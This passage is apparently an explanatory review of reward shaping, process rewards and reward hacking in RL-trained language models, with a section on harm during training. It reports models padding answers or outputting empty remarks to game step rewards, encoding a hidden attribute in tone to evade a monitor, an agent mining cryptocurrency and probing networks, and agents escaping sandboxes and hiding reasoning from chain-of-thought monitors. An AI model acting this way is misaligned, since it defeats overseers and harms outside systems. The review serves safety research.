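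The three versions do not isolate the effect of the distance reward because they also differ in other ways. The original version had no crash penalty. The version with both a distance reward and a penalty gave a reward of 1 per goal, whereas the sparse version that Scherer analyses in detail gave 5. The only pair that differs in the distance reward alone gave 1 per goal, and the sparse agents in that pair did not learn the harder level. The experiment therefore does not show whether a distance reward changes how often a competent policy crashes.

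### An experiment that separates speed from safety

A clearer test would train agents on the same hazards under every combination of two rewards and four safety conditions. One reward would be given only at the goal. The other would add a potential-based reward for progress, with a final potential of 0 however the episode ends. The safety conditions would be no safeguard, a danger penalty, a cost limit and a shield. The potential-based reward leaves the best policies unchanged, so any difference in safety between the two rewards would have to come from the course of learning or from a choice between equally good policies.

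Everything else would have to stay the same, including the starting positions, the number of training steps and the events that end an episode. When Hamilton and colleagues tried to replicate earlier studies of safe reinforcement learning, they found that in some, only the safe agents started from easier positions. In some, the ordinary agents had to continue after a crash, so they also had to learn what to do afterwards. In others, the researchers had tuned the settings of only the new method. Once Hamilton and colleagues accounted for these differences, almost all of the claimed improvements disappeared. In Scherer's circle task, training length differed too. Agents with a crash penalty trained for 5 million steps and agents without one for only 1 million, so the results do not show the effect of the penalty alone.

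The experimenters would count accidents throughout training and test frozen policies from two sets of checkpoints. The first set would match policies by number of training steps, as a developer with a fixed budget would compare them. The second would match them by task return, measured without penalties or shaping rewards.

Suppose agents trained with the progress reward crash less after a million steps, but agents trained without it crash just as rarely once they reach the same return. Shaping would then have sped up learning without producing a safer way of doing the task. If the shaped agents still crash less at equal return, the progress reward has led them to safer behaviour, such as taking a wider path around the hazards. The shaped agents could also crash more at equal steps because they have started to move while the others have barely left the start. Comparing them at equal return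 would remove the advantage that the unshaped agents get from staying still.

The results should include the share of training runs that never reach the chosen return. With SAC, an algorithm that learns from stored experience, Hamilton and colleagues' penalty reduced the spacecraft's speeding from about 375 steps per episode to 18, but the agents docked in fewer than 1% of tests. Leaving such agents out would make the penalty look better than it was. For constrained agents, the experimenters can also vary the cost limit and plot return against cost. *CRAX* did this for the Lagrangian version of PPO with limits of 15, 25 and 35. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than raising it to 35 increased it, so a comparison at a single limit can easily misrepresent the trade-off.

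Shielded agents need to be tested with the shield both on and off, as in the docking study. The same design would also show whether agents that learn faster with barrier rewards break their limits less often, a question Nilaksh and colleagues left open.

Combining a progress reward with a penalty for crashing might produce the most interesting result. A penalised agent that has never reached the goal has an incentive to stay still. A progress reward gives it an incentive to move, which could cause more crashes early in training but allow it to learn a policy that is both safe and useful. Testing either alone would not reveal this effect.

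Such an experiment is practical in simulation. Scherer set the distance reward to zero, and the corresponding term is optional in *CRAX*'s reward functions. *CRAX* trained a PPO agent for 500 million steps in its robot-arm task in 13 minutes on one graphics processor. At that speed, eight combinations with 20 random seeds each would take about 35 hours, although shields would add to this. Distinguishing a failure rate of 2% from one of 4% with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, would require about 1,100 independent test episodes per group. Because training runs differ from one another, those episodes should come from as many separately trained agents as possible.

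## Intermediate rewards and exploration in language-model agents

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict existing text. Many then use reinforcement learning to make it better at mathematics, programming or using tools such as a web browser. In this second stage, the model is the policy. The state is all the text so far, including the task, the model's reasoning and any results from tools. An action is the next token or, in coarser descriptions, the next reasoning step. An episode ends when the model finishes its answer.

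An outcome reward scores only the final answer. In mathematics and programming, a program called a verifier can often check the answer, so Bista writes this reward as 1 if the verifier accepts the answer and 0 otherwise. A process reward scores every intermediate step, and the return is the sum of the scores. These scores usually come from a process reward model, a second neural network trained to judge reasoning. According to *VeriGate* (2026), a trustworthy verifier is hard to exploit, but its reward is sparse and doesn't show which steps were useful, whereas a process reward model gives dense feedback that can be biased or badly calibrated.

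### How step rewards can favour padding

Suppose a process reward model gives 0.9 to each step of a correct four-step solution, 0.1 to a wrong step, and 0.5 to a filler step that is true but useless. It gives 0.95 to a polite remark, which contains no mistake. The table compares four answers. The padded ones contain ten filler steps, and the wrong one has a mistake in one of its four real steps.

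| Answer | Sum of step scores | Lowest step score | Lowest score plus outcome reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct and short | 3.6 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Correct and padded | 8.6 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Wrong and padded | 7.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Polite remark only | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

If the return is the sum of the step rewards, the wrong, padded answer gets a higher return than the correct, short one. Adding an outcome reward of 1 for a correct answer does not change this, since it raises the short answer's return only to 4.6. The bicycle agent's reward had the same flaw, because each filler step earns some reward and no penalty cancels it.

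In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on competition mathematics with an outcome reward plus summed step scores. Its answers grew steadily longer, until some steps consisted of a single word or an emoji. In one answer the return passed 146, although many of the late steps scored below 0.2. The model was also less accurate after training than one trained on the outcome reward alone.

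They proposed two repairs. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold from every score and sets anything above zero to zero. With a threshold of 0.5, good steps and filler steps in the example both earn 0, and only the mistake earns a negative reward. The second, Delta, uses the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps as the reward, so most terms cancel in the total, as they do in potential-based shaping. The total still depends on the scores of particular steps, which the model chooses, so Delta lacks the guarantee that the best policy stays the same. Both repairs stabilised training.

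Language models still pad their output to collect intermediate rewards. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that models often "farm" partial credit by repeating early steps, and it subtracts 0.3 from the reward for answers that loop without reaching the solution. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model learned to write critiques and received a process reward when they resembled human ones. Late in training it repeated identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) concludes that every added shaping term gives the policy something new to exploit.

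### Learning speed

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) provide the most useful comparison of speed. They trained three models on about 8,000 mathematics problems with process rewards only, with outcome rewards only, and with process rewards plus outcome rewards on a tenth of the problems. They used the lowest step score in the answer instead of the sum of the step scores, reasoning that one wrong step is enough to spoil a solution.

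The runs with process rewards needed about 30% of the training steps to reach the same accuracy on a standard test as the runs with outcome rewards. Larger updates do not explain this, because the learning rate for process rewards alone was half that for outcome rewards. But each training step takes more computation when a second network has to score the reasoning, and that network must first be trained, in this case on human judgements of individual reasoning steps. The saving in computing time is therefore less than threefold.

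Faster learning hardly changed the models' final performance. The strongest of the three models averaged 39.5% over five tests before training, 48.3% after training with outcome rewards alone, 49.3% with process rewards alone, and 53.3% with the mixture. However, nine-tenths of the mixture's lead over outcome rewards came from a single test.

### Reward hacking under each kind of reward

Cheng and colleagues also trained models with the usual sum of step scores, but training collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, the models scored around 30%, well below their starting scores. The process reward model gave high scores to steps that planned a solution and low scores to steps that attempted one and got it wrong, so the policy learned to plan without solving anything.

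Taking the lowest score delayed the hacking but didn't prevent it. At about step 270, the policy trained on process rewards alone began to produce empty answers or remarks such as "Happy Birthday." As the table above shows, a remark with no mathematics contains no mistake, so its lowest score can be higher than a real solution's. An outcome reward reverses this ranking, and in the main experiment, outcome rewards on a tenth of the problems were enough to keep training stable. The accuracy figures in the last section don't show the collapse because they come from the best version of each policy saved during training.

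Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a small model using each of two public process reward models, with no outcome reward. With one, the average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never passed 4%. With the other, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero, because the small model had learned to reply with one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step.

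Rephrasing the first policy's answers without changing the mathematics lowered their average score from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained model scored 0.246, so about 43% of the gain came from style. The other 57% does not necessarily reflect better reasoning, since accuracy had barely changed. A weakness of the experiment is that the problems were very hard for a model of this size, and there was no comparison run with outcome rewards, which might also have taught it nothing.

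Fixing one reward hack often leads to another. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), changing the labels used to train the reward model eliminated empty and nonsensical answers, but the policy then put its whole solution into one very long step, which defeats the purpose of scoring individual steps.

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) ranks outcome rewards as the most resistant to hacking, but a verifier that checks only the final answer can miss serious flaws in the rest of the response. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process rewards in their mixture, training collapsed at step 365. A batch of long, repetitive answers triggered the collapse. The verifier marked them correct because they ended in the right number, and five updates ruined the policy. Withholding the reward from answers that a repetition detector caught did not help much, because the model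 learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

None of these failures hurt anyone, but they are evidence about whether a reward measures what its designer wants. This matters for safety because developers now use the same methods to train agents that run code.

### Rewarding steps by approval

Some reward hacks take several steps, each of which looks acceptable. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) designed MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) to remove the incentive for such hacks. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow it. Under MONA, an action earns only its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, which reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be later. The approval is a form of reward shaping, but it must not depend on what actually happens after the action.

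In the first MONA experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. A judge scored whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the task. Suppose thorough tests and trivial tests both earn 1 from the judge, and the code then earns 0.6 on thorough tests and 1 on trivial ones. Ordinary training uses the total reward, which is 1.6 for thorough tests and 2 for trivial ones, so it favours trivial tests. MONA trains the test-writing step on the judge's score alone, which is 1 in both cases, so it favours neither. Which kind of test the model writes then depends on its existing habits.

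Across ten random seeds, models trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward than models trained the ordinary way, but they wrote better code, as judged by separate high-quality tests.

The second experiment involved loan applications. A model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from its own summary. Nationality perfectly predicted the right decision in the invented data, but a monitor penalised any mention of it. The ordinarily trained model never triggered the monitor, yet scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality, because it had learned to signal it by describing the same finances in a warmer or cooler tone. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, this model's decisions changed but the MONA model's did not.

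The third environment was a small grid where an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole. The episode ended when a camera detected this, so an agent that blocked the camera could earn the reward twice. Agents that optimised one step at a time left the camera alone, while those that looked far enough ahead blocked it. When the researchers made the approval signal very noisy, the one-step agent often failed at the task, but an agent with a somewhat longer planning horizon could still complete it without learning to block the camera.

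Approval has to be based on the overseer's judgement rather than on results. In the loan task, the hidden signals came back when the researchers replaced the overseer with a frozen copy of the model that made the decision and scored the summary by how that decision turned out.

MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step, such as writing code that stores the expected answers. It also lowers performance, since an agent can't learn good plans that its overseer doesn't recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using it on the systems of early 2025 and presented it as preparation for much more capable ones. The experiments did not measure learning speed.

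### Bounded rewards and separate costs

Many tasks have no verifier. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead trains the language model to score well with a reward model, which has learned to predict people's choices between pairs of answers. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared ways of transforming the reward model's score and concluded that the reward should have an upper limit, rising quickly at first and then levelling off. Their method centres the score and passes it through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. Centred scores of 0, 2, 4 and 8 become 0.5, 0.88, 0.98 and 0.9997. Raising the score from 4 to 8 therefore adds less than 0.02 to the reward, and such an increase is more likely to come from exploiting the reward model than from improving the answer. In their tests on a model with two billion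 parameters, this method beat the other transformations. However, the sigmoid preserves the ranking of answers, so it weakens the incentive to hack without removing it.

A single score also mixes helpfulness with harm. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separates the two by having annotators compare answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model, and the harmlessness comparisons train a cost model, whose output is positive for a harmful answer and negative for a harmless one. The language model is then trained to increase expected reward, with a Lagrange multiplier keeping expected cost under a limit.

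The limit applies only to the average, so very cautious answers to some questions can offset harmful answers to others. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, therefore penalised violations separately for each prompt. Both methods concern what a model writes, and it is not obvious how a cost model trained on chat answers would score a command that deletes a file.

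### Harm during training runs

Language models explore by sampling. During training, the model attempts the same task several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and the training algorithm reinforces the attempts that score best. This across-episode exploration is harmless while the model produces only text that nobody acts on. Once the model can run code, every sampled action takes effect, so developers contain the effects with a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that restricts what the code can reach.

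*Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on an agent called ROME, describes a case in which this containment was incomplete. A firewall at Alibaba Cloud reported a burst of violations from the training servers, and the team first suspected a configuration error or an intruder. The alerts recurred at irregular intervals, and the team found from the training logs that they coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools. The agent had probed internal networks, opened a connection to an outside machine and used the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency, none of which it had been told to do or needed to do for its tasks.

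The training curves had shown no sign of these actions, as expected when the reward does not penalize them. In response, the team built training data and simulated attacks that focused on harmful actions, disregard of instructions and limits, and concealment.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, run with reduced safeguards, broke into another company's systems in July 2026. It traces some of the behaviour to training runs in May and June. Agents that were supposed to work alone and offline found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet through a shared internal service for installing software. As one run went on, agents tried more often to find hidden files or the code that graded the tasks. Training then reinforced this behaviour, which OpenAI thinks may have made the model more inclined to use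 similar methods in July.

A sandbox works like a shield that limits where actions can have effects, without judging the actions themselves. An agent can learn during training to exploit gaps in the sandbox, just as an agent learned to exploit gaps in the Blocker in Road Runner. This can happen even when staff are careful, since some of the flaws involved were previously unknown.

OpenAI has since introduced stricter isolation and tighter limits on internet access. It also requires automated monitoring of the chain of thought, the model's written reasoning, in all training runs where models above a certain capability use tools. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Such a rule would have mattered in May. An internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access that month, but the people who handled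 the security response in July did not learn of their significance.

On an impossible task, an outcome reward gives 0 to every honest attempt and 1 to a successful cheat, so it can only teach a model to cheat. OpenAI is expanding the use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. The size of this reward matters in the same way as the size of a danger penalty. If stopping earns 0.5, it has a higher expected reward than any cheat that works less than half the time, but also than an honest attempt at a hard task with a 40% chance of success. A grader that can distinguish broken tasks from hard ones avoids this problem by rewarding stopping only on broken tasks.

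Monitoring a model's chain of thought also has limits. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's evaluations found that the chain of thought of its Astra model reveals substantially less about potential misbehaviour. Using a monitor's verdict as a process reward could make this worse, because a model can raise its score by leaving incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning, and monitors depend on those thoughts as evidence.

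The public learns about harm in training mostly from what developers choose to publish. Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*, lists cases from training and evaluation in which unreleased models hid errors, misused credentials or moved files online. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI rated two further cases as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months afterwards. A list of cases also does not give a rate of harm, so comparing the harm caused by different training methods would require the number of episodes and a consistent search for violations.

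### Shaping which motivations a model explores

According to a 2026 proposal, models explore motivations as well as actions during training, and safety researchers pay too little attention to the exploration of motivations. Here, "motivations" means high-level internal features that help determine behaviour across many situations. The term is not a claim that models have feelings or desires.

The argument starts from the fact that many motivations lead to the same rewarded action. A model that is kind and one that pretends to be kind can behave identically throughout training, so the reward cannot distinguish them. They differ only in situations that training did not cover. Blocking a high-reward action gives the model a reason to find a way around the block, possibly by deception. Steering the model towards a better motivation for the same action does not reduce its reward, so there should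 be less pressure to resist.

They also think that nobody will do this work by default, because companies have strong reasons to improve how models search for successful actions but much less reason to care why a model chose a successful action. They consider reinforcement learning the riskiest stage of training because it adds the last large gain in capability, favours reasoning aimed at results, and can pull a model away from the character that earlier training gave it.

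The paper cites as evidence experiments at Anthropic in which models that learned to hack rewards also began to behave badly in unrelated ways, including sabotage. Telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable in that setting, a technique called inoculation prompting, changed how far the bad behaviour spread, even though the hacking continued. The paper acknowledges that no existing result separates the effect of exploring motivations from other explanations.

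*OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* makes a related suggestion under the name "motive reinforcement". If a model treats its training as a way to become more useful to people, and this shapes what it writes, then rewarding its successful answers should also strengthen the values behind them. Rewards would equally strengthen a bad motive that produced a successful answer.

One commenter questioned the central step of the 2026 proposal. If many motivations fit the same rewarded action, deceptive ones do too, so the commenter asked why freedom to choose among them should make deception less likely. The authors replied that the pressure to deceive comes from the conflict between a constraint and the reward. This explains why a well-motivated model would have little reason to become deceptive, but it leaves part of the objection unanswered, because the reward still does nothing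 to correct a model that is already deceptive.

Another exchange was about whether developers could mark some training as skills practice, so that ruthless behaviour learned there would not become part of the model's general character. A commenter pointed out that the same training would then have to produce skills that carry over to other situations and values that do not. The commenter thought this might be possible but would need experiments, and preferred to start with tasks that cannot be hacked and that a helpful model would have good reason to do well.

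The same discussion produced a more technical alternative. If researchers could identify the internal features that correspond to a model's character, they could direct all changes to those features during training into a separate, removable component. They could watch this component for sudden shifts, trace the shifts to the tasks responsible, and discard the component at the end. The model would have no incentive to hide these changes, because nothing would stop it from changing in this way during training. The method's proposer was still working on finding the right features.
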